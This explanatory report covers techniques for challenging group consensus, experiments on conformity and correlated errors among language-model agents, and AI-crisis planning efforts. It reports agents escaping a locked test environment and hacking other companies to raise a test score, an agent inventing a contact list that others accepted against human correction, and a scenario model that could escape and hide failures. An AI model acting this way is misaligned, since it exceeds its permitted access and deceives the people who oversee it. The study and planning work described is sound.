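Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) does poorly in trials, although it looks well suited to a team that has settled on one answer too early. *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covers six experiments and concludes that the method as a whole does little or nothing to improve the quality of judgements and may reduce it. In the experiment by Mandel and colleagues, analysts told to use ACH gave less consistent and slightly less accurate probabilities than analysts who used no technique.

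One explanation is that the grid treats each item of evidence separately. If the temperature gauge and the second alarm share a power supply, the analyst may be counting one piece of evidence twice. People may also use the method badly. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), participants failed to apply it properly, and they showed no bias towards guilt for it to correct. A crew with an alarm sounding is unlikely to use the grid better, even if the study only tested poor use.

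According to the review, some parts of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) may help. The first step, listing the possible explanations, is a good candidate. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to such pairs of questions should add up to 100%, but across 280 pairs the totals averaged 110%. People find it easier to think of reasons why a statement is true than why it is false, so whichever explanation a team considers first has an advantage. In 2002 American analysts asked whether Iraq was importing aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. This was plausible, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Asking what the tubes were for would not have favoured either explanation.

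A red team is a group from outside the planning staff whose job is to attack the plan. The evidence for red teams comes mostly from the people who run them. Miller led one that reviewed strategies and concepts for the Pentagon from 2002 to 2007. He and his co-author report that in a couple of dozen reviews, the team and its sponsors always learned something new from holding a premortem. This is weak evidence, because people would learn something new from almost any hour spent criticising a plan, and there were no comparable plans without a red team. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, noted that there was little evidence on how the intelligence community applies its structured techniques or whether they work. There is also little evidence on how red teams are used or whether they work.

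### Training people to challenge, and calling in someone new

Elaine Bromiley's nurses saw the problem but had no way to make the doctors stop. Training in how to challenge seniors gives junior staff phrases to use and practice in using them, and teaches seniors how to respond. Speaking up is linked to better performance in simulated anaesthesia, but that doesn't show that this training would produce the same gain.

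Trials of team training cover much more than challenge. Grote and Kozlowski (2023), in *Teamwork doesn't just happen*, collect the meta-analyses. In one, based on 72 training programmes and 8,439 participants, the average trained team showed better teamwork than about three-quarters of untrained teams (effect size 0.68). In another, team training also improved performance. Reviewing what went well and badly after an exercise had an average effect of 0.79 across 915 teams, but the results varied so much that perhaps one in six showed no benefit or some harm.

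These are the largest bodies of evidence for any method teams use to correct themselves, but they don't isolate the effect of the part that breaks false agreement. A course may improve performance by teaching people to hand over information clearly, yet leave a junior nurse unwilling to voice a doubt. Grote and Kozlowski also note that fatal aircraft accidents in the United States have fallen continuously since the government required team training for flight crews. Aircraft, warning systems and air traffic control improved over the same years, so training can't account for the whole decline.

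The last method is to call in someone who has not seen the case. Ortega and Nasrullah advise anaesthetists to get a second opinion and to avoid biasing colleagues with their own conclusions. Together, these suggest that the newcomer should look at the patient and the monitors and give an opinion before hearing the team's diagnosis. The advice is sensible, since a newcomer who hears "it's bronchospasm" on the way in is much less useful, but Ortega and Nasrullah do not support it with a trial. The newcomer also lacks the history and may suggest something that the team ruled out ten minutes earlier. The team could make this less likely by listing what it has tried without giving its diagnosis.

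### What a challenge costs

A method that makes teams abandon wrong diagnoses will sometimes make them abandon right ones. Suppose a challenge leads a crew to drop a wrong diagnosis half the time and a right one 5% of the time, and that the crew always replaces a wrong diagnosis with the right one and a right diagnosis with a wrong one. If the crew is initially wrong in 30 of every 100 cases, the challenge corrects 15 errors and adds 3.5, leaving 18.5. If the crew is initially wrong in only 2 of every 100, the challenge corrects 1 error and adds 4.9, leaving 5.9. Under these assumptions, the challenge reduces errors only when the crew is initially wrong in more than about 9% of cases.

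Routine use of a strong challenge could therefore harm a competent team doing familiar work. It makes more sense to save it for cases where an error is unusually likely. Ortega and Nasrullah advise clinicians not to keep repeating an action that gives the same result, and such repetition is a usable trigger for a challenge. When a treatment has failed twice, the diagnosis behind it is much more likely to be wrong than it was at the start.

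The most obvious drawback of these methods is the time they take, which varies. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared 25 groups on a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to finish their plans. A premortem usually takes an hour or two, but the cadets' experience suggests that a short version need not slow a team down.

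Dissent also strains relationships. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes role-played dissent as an attempt to get the benefits of disagreement without the conflict and dislike that come with it. Grote and Kozlowski cite a correlation between cohesion and performance of 0.46 in teams whose members depend heavily on one another, and 0.21 in other teams. Surgical teams and flight crews are highly interdependent, so they may have the most to lose from a challenge that leaves bad feeling. The correlation probably overstates this risk, because good performance also makes teams more cohesive.

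Miller and Rosenblum (2017) warn that in government, the results of a premortem, or even the fact that officials held one, may leak and weaken support for a strategy. Opponents can also use a premortem to water the plan down or to delay it in an attempt to remove every risk. Miller and Rosenblum therefore held theirs quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. This protects frank discussion, but unrecorded objections are easy to drop. British officials lost track even of objections that were in the minutes.

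The drawback that researchers have measured least is that these methods can become rituals. If a team holds a premortem before every project, its members may learn which reasons are safe to read out. If the same person is always the devil's advocate, the others may come to expect the objections and feel no need to answer them. Most of these trials used a method once, with people who were new to it, so they can't show whether it still works after repeated use.

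### Minutes or weeks

The methods compare as follows. The times are rough, and cover use rather than learning the method.

| Method | Main result in trials | Time to use |
|---|---|---|
| Reading about overconfidence | More accurate probabilities from individuals | About two minutes |
| Adjusting and averaging separate estimates | Much smaller errors in analysts' probabilities | Minutes |
| Team training, including debriefs | Better teamwork and performance, but no separate test of challenge | Seconds, after days or weeks of practice |
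| Devil's advocate | Better judgements than with no critic, fewer and poorer solutions than with a real dissenter | Part of a meeting |
| Premortem | More reasons and lower confidence, better risk lists in one trial and better performance in another | An hour or two, less in a short version |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Little or no gain, possible harm | Hours |
| Red team | Favourable accounts from practitioners | Days to weeks |
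| Fresh observer | Advice without a trial | Minutes |

A team whose patient can't breathe has no time for most of these methods. It can use what its members have already practised, and it can call someone in. No trial has shown that either breaks a shared wrong diagnosis, but calling for help has little downside if another person can keep treating the patient. A control-room crew with half an hour can also have each member write down observations separately, and can list rival explanations before choosing one.

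Planners have weeks, so they can bring in people who already disagree with the plan, which is the method with the clearest advantage over appointing a critic. They have to do this before the group forms its view, because a dissenter who joins after months of agreement faces a finished plan and colleagues who have defended it to their ministers.

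## Experiments on AI systems that agree on wrong answers

If nobody on a planning team disagrees with the plan, the team could ask AI systems for a second opinion. Suppose a ministry shows its draft to five AI assistants, and all five name the danger the planners already had in mind. The assistants may be copies of one model, or different models that tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than agreement among five independent advisers.

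The assistants discussed here are large language models, which learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. An "agent" is such a model running in a loop so that it can use tools and take several steps towards a goal. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe two ways a group of agents can reach a false consensus. Models with common training make the same errors, and models shift towards what other agents say, partly because their training rewards agreeable answers. Collecting separate answers first guards against agents influencing each other but not against errors they share, as with human crews.

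### Different models, same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. According to Reid and colleagues, this happened about 60% of the time across more than 350 models. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time. Some of the excess arises because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, even to models with nothing in common.

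More accurate models made more similar errors, as did models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. A team that consults the two best models available may therefore be choosing two that make similar errors.

The overlap in wrong answers varies widely between pairs of models, however. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared four pairs on hard science questions. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer 46.5% of the time for one pair and 2.1% for another. Part of that gap reflects how often the models err, but it suggests that the choice of second model matters.

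Planners often want a forecast, such as how quickly a danger will arrive. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. By the earlier formula for averaging correlated judgements, averaging three such models leaves about 85% of one model's squared error, while averaging three people whose errors correlate at 0.2 leaves about 47% of one person's. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from earlier research. Also, forecasters who give similar, sensible probabilities will err together whenever an event surprises everyone.

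### Seven wrong answers

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested whether models abandon a correct answer to match a group in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. They used 12 models on nine tasks, including a text version of Solomon Asch's experiment on judging the length of lines. They showed each model the same wrong answer from seven other participants and counted how often it gave up the answer it had reached alone and adopted the wrong one.

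In some trials they also told the model which group it and the others belonged to. The groups were AI systems and humans, the model's own family and GPT models, or simply "blue" and "green". The averages across these groupings were:

| Source of the wrong majority | Trials in which the model adopted its answer |
|---|---|
| Participants without group labels | 13.3% |
| The model's own group | 16.7% |
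| The other group | 7.6% |
| The model's own group, with one correct answer from the other group | 21.4% |
| The other group, with one correct answer from the model's own group | 5.2% |

Models conformed less than people did in a similar 1990 experiment, where conformity was 32% without groups, 58% when the majority came from a person's own group and 8% when it came from the other group. In Asch's experiments, one person giving the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. But with models, a correct answer from a member of the wrong majority's group made no significant difference, and one from outside that group made models more likely to follow a majority of their own group. This last effect was weakest when the groups were AI systems and humans, the case closest to a planner contradicting several assistants.

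The lower rate for the other group looks like good judgement only because the majority was always wrong. A model that discounts answers because of a "green" label would also discount correct ones.

When the researchers asked models to reason step by step, conformity in trials without group labels fell from 13.3% to 6.7% and most of the group effects disappeared. The figures in the table may therefore overstate the problem for models that reason at length by default. One small model also raised the average by conforming in 40.8% of trials without labels, while no other model exceeded 16.9%. Soffer and colleagues still consider the problem a practical concern and cite the agents that broke into the AI repository Hugging Face in July 2026 and called themselves "the swarm".

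### Following a hint

Models can also follow a group that has not stated a view. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a model the same case to judge separately. In one case, a bank compliance officer must decide whether to allow a $5 million transfer that passes through several new, anonymous digital wallets, block it or send it for review. The right answer was to send it for review.

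Each copy then saw comments, written by the researchers, that hinted the group leaned towards a wrong answer but did not mention a vote. Across 480 cases, all nine models became less accurate. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the smallest drop, from 78.7% to 66.0%, and Qwen-2.5-7B had the largest, from 77.0% to 29.2%. In 47.3% of Qwen-2.5-7B's cases, at least three of the four copies answered correctly alone and at most one did after seeing the comments.

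The researchers also asked each copy what the others had privately decided. The copies guessed wrong 56% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. Kennedy's advisers made a similar mistake in the Bay of Pigs meetings, when they took silence for agreement. When each copy saw what the others had actually decided, accuracy for Qwen-2.5-7B returned to 77.1%, and most other models recovered too, but accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 59.8% to 56.1%.

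This doesn't prove that mistaken beliefs about the group caused the errors, because the comments may have been persuasive in themselves, as Sheshanarayana and colleagues acknowledge. The recovery is also hard to interpret, since the private answers were mostly right and any model that adopted them would have improved. If the copies had started with the same wrong answer, revealing it would probably have reinforced it.

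### Finding the fault in a trading firm

The experiment closest to a control room with an alarm sounding is by Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*. They used a simulated trading firm run by 12 agents with different jobs, all using the same underlying model. The researchers planted a fault in one agent, then asked all 12 to work out what had gone wrong. Each agent wrote its own assessment and voted on the culprit. In a second version, agents read one another's assessments before voting, and in a third, they could also question one another. The researchers repeated this with three models, and the group identified the culprit in the following share of cases:

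| Model | Voting after writing an assessment alone | After reading all the assessments | After also questioning one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85% | 36% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 83% | 34% | 48% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 67% | 54% | 50% |

The firm's data contained a harmless but odd feed that listed financial results from the future. Most agents mentioned it in their assessments, but when they voted alone, they usually named the real fault. After reading the assessments, many agents added the analyst linked to the feed to their votes. That analyst then drew as much support as the real culprit, and the group often chose the wrong one. With DeepSeek, the share of cases in which all 12 agents cast the same vote rose from zero to 55%. The agents had in effect begun looking for what was strange instead of what caused the failure, much as the crew of Flight 401 became absorbed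 in an indicator light.

Sharing assessments did not always do this much harm. In a simulated rehabilitation clinic and a collection of shorter, more general tasks, it made votes more uniform but did not significantly change accuracy. The harm seems to depend on a conspicuous false lead, and real emergencies often contain one.

The experiment is also evidence that copies of one model can provide more than a single opinion. In all nine combinations of model and task, agents that voted after writing their own assessments did better as a group than one model reading the full record. Each agent had done a different job and assessed the failure from that position. Five assistants that all receive the same briefing from a ministry would not have this advantage.

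### Who talks to whom

Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, varied the links between seven agents that judged 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes. A single GPT-4o judged 70% of the claims correctly. When each agent saw only two others' answers, groups using GPT-4o got 79% right and took about five rounds to agree. When every agent saw all the others' answers, they got 85% right and agreed in about three and a half rounds. But with more links, more of the wrong answers came with high confidence.

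The experiment's rule for updating answers explains part of this. It combines an agent's answer with its neighbours' answers, weighting each by the agent's stated confidence. At the setting used for these figures, an agent's own answer counts as much as those of three equally confident neighbours. Two neighbours can't overturn it unless they are much more confident, but six can. In a fully connected group, an early majority can therefore quickly override an agent that is right. Models that decide for themselves how to weigh their peers' answers might behave differently.

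Han and colleagues also tested groups in which one agent made the final decision. When that agent was GPT-3.5, its answer matched those of the other GPT-3.5 agents 81% of the time and those of the GPT-4o agents 69% of the time, although the GPT-4o agents were more accurate. Han and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards the same model, but copies of a model would match more often even without such a bias, because they make the same mistakes.

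### Three thousand failed discussions

These experiments create wrong agreement by design, so they can't show how often it arises in ordinary discussions between agents. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 7,300 tasks in medicine, finance, ethics, coding and other subjects, typically with three, five or seven agents. The agents first answered separately, then saw one another's answers and could revise their own. Of the 3,543 discussions that ended in a wrong answer, the researchers classified the 3,211 that lasted more than one round.

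In 1,913 of these discussions (60%), agents reached premature consensus, meaning they agreed without checking whether the answer was right. In 571 of those, the group locked in to an early answer. In 1,993 discussions (62%), agents kept misunderstanding the question after someone had offered a correction or a competing view. The categories overlap, so one discussion can count in several.

Like Janis's fiascos, failed discussions need to be compared with successful ones. Pitre and colleagues examined 500 successful discussions and found premature consensus in 20% of them, against 71% of failed discussions on the same subjects. Reasoning errors were equally common in both sets, at 35%, which suggests that the successful groups corrected more of their mistakes. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because the language model that classified the discussions was told to look for what went wrong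 in the failed ones but was not told the outcome of the successful ones. Human annotators agreed fairly closely with its labels on a sample of 200 failures, but that doesn't correct for the difference in instructions.

Discussion still corrected more mistakes than it introduced. Groups reached the right answer about a third of the time when the first majority was wrong, and abandoned the right answer about 9% of the time when the first majority had it. On ethics questions, however, 12% of discussions moved from a correct majority to a wrong answer and only 3% moved the other way.

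Groups that agreed in the first round were right 82% of the time, compared with 46% for groups that needed more rounds, though easier questions probably explain part of this gap. Adding agents did little to help, and as groups grew from three agents to seven, the share of discussions in which a wrong group answer overrode a correct minority rose from 11% to 18%. Letting agents look up sources cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 75% to 36%.

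Using a mix of models doesn't guarantee that errors get corrected either. Reid and colleagues describe the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, while four of them were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, created an empty file with a matching name, and the others treated the file as proof that the list existed. The four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

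### From benchmark questions to a planning team

None of these experiments involved planning for a crisis. Most used questions with known answers. A team planning for an unfamiliar emergency can't check its plan against a known answer, so it may not notice a mistake that its AI assistants share. Some of the models were old or small, including GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1-8B. Newer models may resist a wrong majority better, since step-by-step reasoning halved conformity. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, so as models improve, conformity could cause less false consensus while shared mistakes cause more.

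*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) studied how people use advice from several AI systems. People made predictions about income, reoffending and dating, then saw the predictions of a panel of AI systems and could revise their own. With a panel of three, accuracy improved in most cases, whether the panel agreed or not. With a panel of five, a nearly even split made people uncertain and undermined their decisions. When all five systems agreed, they were usually right, and people did well by following them. This supports treating unanimity as a good sign in such tasks, but it is little evidence of what people do when a unanimous panel is wrong.

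It also doesn't show whether people who consult the same model come to think alike. This could matter even if the model gives good advice. Suppose five planners each misjudge a danger 30% of the time, independently. A majority is wrong about 16% of the time, but all five are wrong together only about once in 400 cases. If all five instead adopt the answer of one assistant that is wrong 10% of the time, each planner becomes more accurate, and so does the majority. But all five are then wrong together 10% of the time, with no planner left to object.

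Researchers could test this by giving planning teams the same fictional crisis. In some teams, every member would consult the same assistant. In others, each member would use a different model, and the remaining teams would work without AI. Scoring each member's view before and after the advice would show whether the assistant made members' views more accurate, more alike or both. The case should include some facts the assistant does not have, because real planners often know things the model hasn't been told.

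## Joint planning for an AI crisis: would it fix one picture of the risk?

Many people already plan together for an AI crisis, though no single body is in charge. Forecasters publish scenarios and rehearse them with staff from AI companies and the US Congress. Employees of rival companies sign joint letters, and governments agree to alert one another to serious incidents.

The argument that joint planning for an AI crisis could backfire has five steps. Planning together makes the planners think alike. Without experts or feedback, it doesn't make them more accurate. Sharing a plan discourages them from looking for alternatives. Events depart from the plan. The mismatch does more harm than good coordination can make up for. Something similar happened to British pandemic planners, but any of these steps might not hold for AI.

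### A scenario and its rehearsals

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is one of the most detailed public accounts of how an AI crisis might unfold. The project is a small forecasting nonprofit directed by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI. He and his co-authors follow an invented American company, OpenBrain, as it builds AI systems that speed up its own research.

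The danger in the story comes from both the AI systems and the race to build them. By January 2027, OpenBrain's safety staff find that if their newest model escaped and tried to survive, it might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. Meanwhile, Chinese intelligence agencies plan to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

In the story, AI advances during 2027 from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating every human at every task. This pace was roughly the authors' median guess, but they thought it could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster, so the change could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. The main sign of progress is how much AI speeds up the company's research, which runs at one and a half times the normal pace in early 2026 and at three times the normal pace a year later.

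*AI 2027* doesn't claim that events will follow this path. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that it is still valuable to work through a specific hypothesis in detail, even an unlikely one. This is a good reason to write a scenario, but not to base a plan on only one.

The group also runs a four-hour tabletop exercise for 8 to 14 people, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. It has run the exercise more than 30 times, with participants including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. Some of them might well have to respond to a real crisis.

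Every run starts in the scenario's April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human, and China has stolen it. The runs then diverge, though most end with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The AI does what people intend in some runs but not in others. Every run includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a world war.

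Participants therefore explore many responses to one opening situation. They can't ask whether better security would have prevented the theft, just as participants in Exercise Cygnus couldn't ask whether anyone could have contained the virus. The organisers start there because they consider it the last point in the scenario that comes anywhere close to a robust prediction, and because they think governments are unlikely to step in earlier. A planner might want to question that assumption.

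*AI 2027* drew on about 25 exercises, and the exercises now start from its scenario. Participants who find the opening situation convincing may be recognising earlier participants' ideas.

Another exercise, Intelligence Rising, dates from 2018, and Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues have described what its facilitators learned. Its players act as states such as the US and China, and developers such as Alphabet and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. Players in both exercises rehearse a race. The exercises could share a bias, but the race is also real, so this similarity alone doesn't show that either team is wrong.

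### What companies and governments have agreed

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures when The Next Web reported it in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and 1,324 when the programmer and blogger Willison wrote about it. Zvi reproduces the letter in the blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and says that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

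The signers write that leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. They say society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They are not asking for a pause now, but they want the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

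Two months later, President Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. The signers included the heads of Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended but didn't sign.

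Each company promised four layers of control: monitoring of its models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, mentions cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". A government task force, announced on 4 October, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), so an official American picture of the risk may not appear until February 2027.

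The US and China agreed in September 2026 to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In a November speech, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries want to use it to prevent a misunderstanding between their systems, compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and alert each other directly to serious incidents (Business Standard, 2026, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*). Bessent also said that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

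The assumptions behind these four efforts compare as follows:

| | Danger | Speed | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | AI that automates research and might escape, and theft of models by China | About a year from research engineer to better than all humans, perhaps five times slower or faster | How much AI speeds up research |
| Pacing the Frontier | Automated research that outruns security and oversight | Perhaps soon, but hard to predict | Companies coming close to automating research |
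| White House accord | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack | No forecast, though the signers may support laws as the technology evolves | Whatever each company's monitors and auditors find |
| US–China dialogue | Misunderstanding between the countries, and AI that acts without human judgement | No forecast, though Bessent expects the need for joint work to grow as AI advances | A serious incident that one side reports |

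### Agreement on the danger, disagreement on the rest

The four pictures overlap most on the danger. In each, AI systems do things that people didn't intend or can't keep up with. One commenter in an online discussion of *AI 2027* thought it reflected the default predictions of certain well-informed circles, which had grown fairly broad. Scenario writers also exchange ideas. The Centre for Future Generations, a European research group, built several scenarios and sought feedback from an independent group of experts, which should guard against a single framing, but it also gathered informal feedback from existing projects, including *AI 2027*.

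But forecasters disagree about speed, and even two who wrote the same scenario differed by a few years on when superintelligence might arrive. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was 2029, and he expected superintelligence about a year later. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland put full automation of coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence about two years after that.

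Within months, both had moved their dates earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's forecast moved earlier by a similar amount. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.

Forecasters also disagree about what counts as a sign that human-level AI is near. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people who expect human-level AI before 2030 tend to predict higher scores on standard tests. But someone can expect high scores and still think human-level AI is far off, because they consider the scores a poor measure of progress towards it. This is a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. Two planners who disagree on this could see the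 same test result and reach opposite conclusions about whether to act.

Some critics also reject the danger. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) calls the scenario's forecasts "way off" and predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened beyond the existing hype, and that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself.

People who accept the danger often want different remedies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* describes an earlier open letter, with more than 50,000 signatures, that called for a moratorium on superintelligence. The July letter asked only for the means to slow down. When other AI companies signed a letter supporting models that anyone can download, Anthropic did not sign it and published its own position. In November 2026, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", while Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari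 called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

So the field has no single picture of AI risk, but the people who attend exercises and sign letters may have more similar views. Someone who expects human-level AI only decades from now has less reason to spend an afternoon rehearsing for 2027. Planners may then mistake agreement among the participants for agreement among everyone who knows the subject.

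### A test in July 2026

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The incident was far smaller than the crises planners rehearse, but it shows how well their assumptions held up.

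*AI 2027* got the timing wrong. In the scenario, safety staff discover in January 2027 that a model might be able to break into other systems if it escaped. Real agents escaped and broke into other systems about six months before that date, although AI was advancing more slowly than in the scenario on most measures. In early 2026, Lifland and his colleagues had thought it unclear how well AI systems could hack without human help.

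The direction of the attack also differed from the scenario, whose main security problem is a foreign government breaking into an AI company. These agents broke out of one company and into others, and they did it to pass a test, without needing any wish to survive. The scenario came close on motive, since a model in it hides its failures to get better ratings. It included most of the elements of what happened but in a different order, so a planner waiting for its warning signs in sequence would have been caught off guard.

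The critic who expected nothing scary did no better.

Plans then changed fairly quickly, whereas Britain had kept a mistaken pandemic strategy for nine years. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own model training, and that the industry might have to slow down so that society could adapt. The letter followed a week later, though collecting more than a thousand signatures from rival companies probably took longer. By 29 September the six executives had signed an accord that specifically covers models that hack.

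Ten weeks may still be too slow, because at the fast end of the range in *AI 2027*, the whole transition from research engineer to superhuman AI would take about as long. The changes were also modest. The companies promised to monitor their own models, and in September Trump was still reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

A break-in is also an unusually clear signal. It happens on a particular day, harms someone outside the company, and is hard to dismiss as a faulty gauge reading. Planners can more easily fit gradual departures from a forecast into their existing picture of the risk, so they may take much longer to react to them.

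### Rivals can share a mistake

Rival companies and governments don't face the pressure to agree that Janis described in close groups. Chinese officials don't stay silent to keep American officials comfortable. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. AI companies compete for the same customers and have publicly disagreed over downloadable models.

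But people can share a mistake without any pressure to agree, and of Janis's conditions for groupthink, closeness has the weakest evidence. Separate agencies came to believe that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction because they relied on the same thin evidence. AI companies also use many of the same tests, and their planners may consult AI assistants that make the same errors.

Rivalry can also produce a shared belief. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would prefer that both slow down, but neither will do so alone because it expects the other to race ahead. Both sides act on this same model of the situation, so neither finds out whether the other would have slowed down. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If Chinese leaders reason the same way about American models, each side's behaviour confirms the other's fear. Rehearsing a race many times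 could strengthen this belief in a group, although a few runs in which the players find a way to stop might weaken it.

There is little direct evidence that joint AI planning makes people think alike. The AI Futures Project reports that many participants found its exercise helpful for thinking about how powerful AI might develop, which suggests that it influences them but not that it makes them agree. A four-hour exercise may do little to change the views of people who have thought about AI for years. Researchers could test this by asking participants to forecast the same events before and after an exercise, and again months later. If the forecasts converged without becoming more accurate, that would support the first two steps of the worry.

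### Where feedback is possible

When nobody has been through a crisis, there are no experts to measure a plan against, but forecasters can still check a scenario's dated predictions. The AI Futures Project compared the 2025 forecasts in *AI 2027* with what had happened and estimated that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace.

This estimate depends on how they combine the results. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, but treating every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They prefer the lower figures because 7 of the 15 individual predictions are about computing power, which they consider less central. They are assessing their own forecast, but they chose the method that makes it look worse and published every prediction in a spreadsheet that others can check.

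The individual predictions varied in accuracy. The best score on a standard test of fixing software bugs was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The authors had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but they now think the gap between the top American companies is closer to zero to two months.

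For planning, the gap between companies matters more than the test scores. A plan for the leading company to slow down and make its systems safer depends on how far ahead it is. With a nine-month lead it could pause for a long time, but with a one-month lead it would have to persuade its competitors to pause as well. The forecast was only slightly wrong about how fast AI would improve, but it may have been badly wrong about who needs to cooperate.

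The authors say they write a detailed scenario, wait, and check whether events are roughly on track or going in a different direction entirely. If events are on track, they adjust the forecast to be faster or slower. This is much better than never checking, but it makes revising the speed easy and gives no procedure for events that go in a different direction. A forecaster could keep the same story and move its dates each year, much as the fixated doctors kept returning to their first diagnosis. The authors have changed more than the dates, since they published the finding about the gap themselves, but they state no rule for how many such surprises should make them write a different story.

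The forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. At the 65% pace, the transition from full automation of coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved that window to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Then, in the spring, Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding earlier, and in August the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly again. People merely protecting a first guess would be unlikely to move away from it and then partly back.

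None of this tests the part of the scenario that planners most need to get right. Those events come after the exercise begins, and nobody can yet check predictions about them. The authors also doubt that anyone will be very confident, even at the end of 2026, about whether the transition will begin in 2027, so the feedback may arrive when little time is left to plan.

### Does a shared plan narrow the search?

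In hidden-profile experiments, groups that agreed at the start talked for less time and brought up fewer facts than groups that disagreed. Something similar could happen to planners who all accept the same opening scenario. They might spend hours debating how to respond to the theft of a model and never ask whether theft is the main problem.

Writing a scenario can also have the opposite effect. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many policy proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make things better. Suppose a government plans to shut down a dangerous model. To write the story, the planner must decide who notices the danger, who gives the order, and what happens if a competitor has a copy. Each answer may expose a gap that is easy to miss in an abstract proposal. The exercise resembles a premortem and has the same limit,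 because the writer judges what is plausible from their own picture of the danger.

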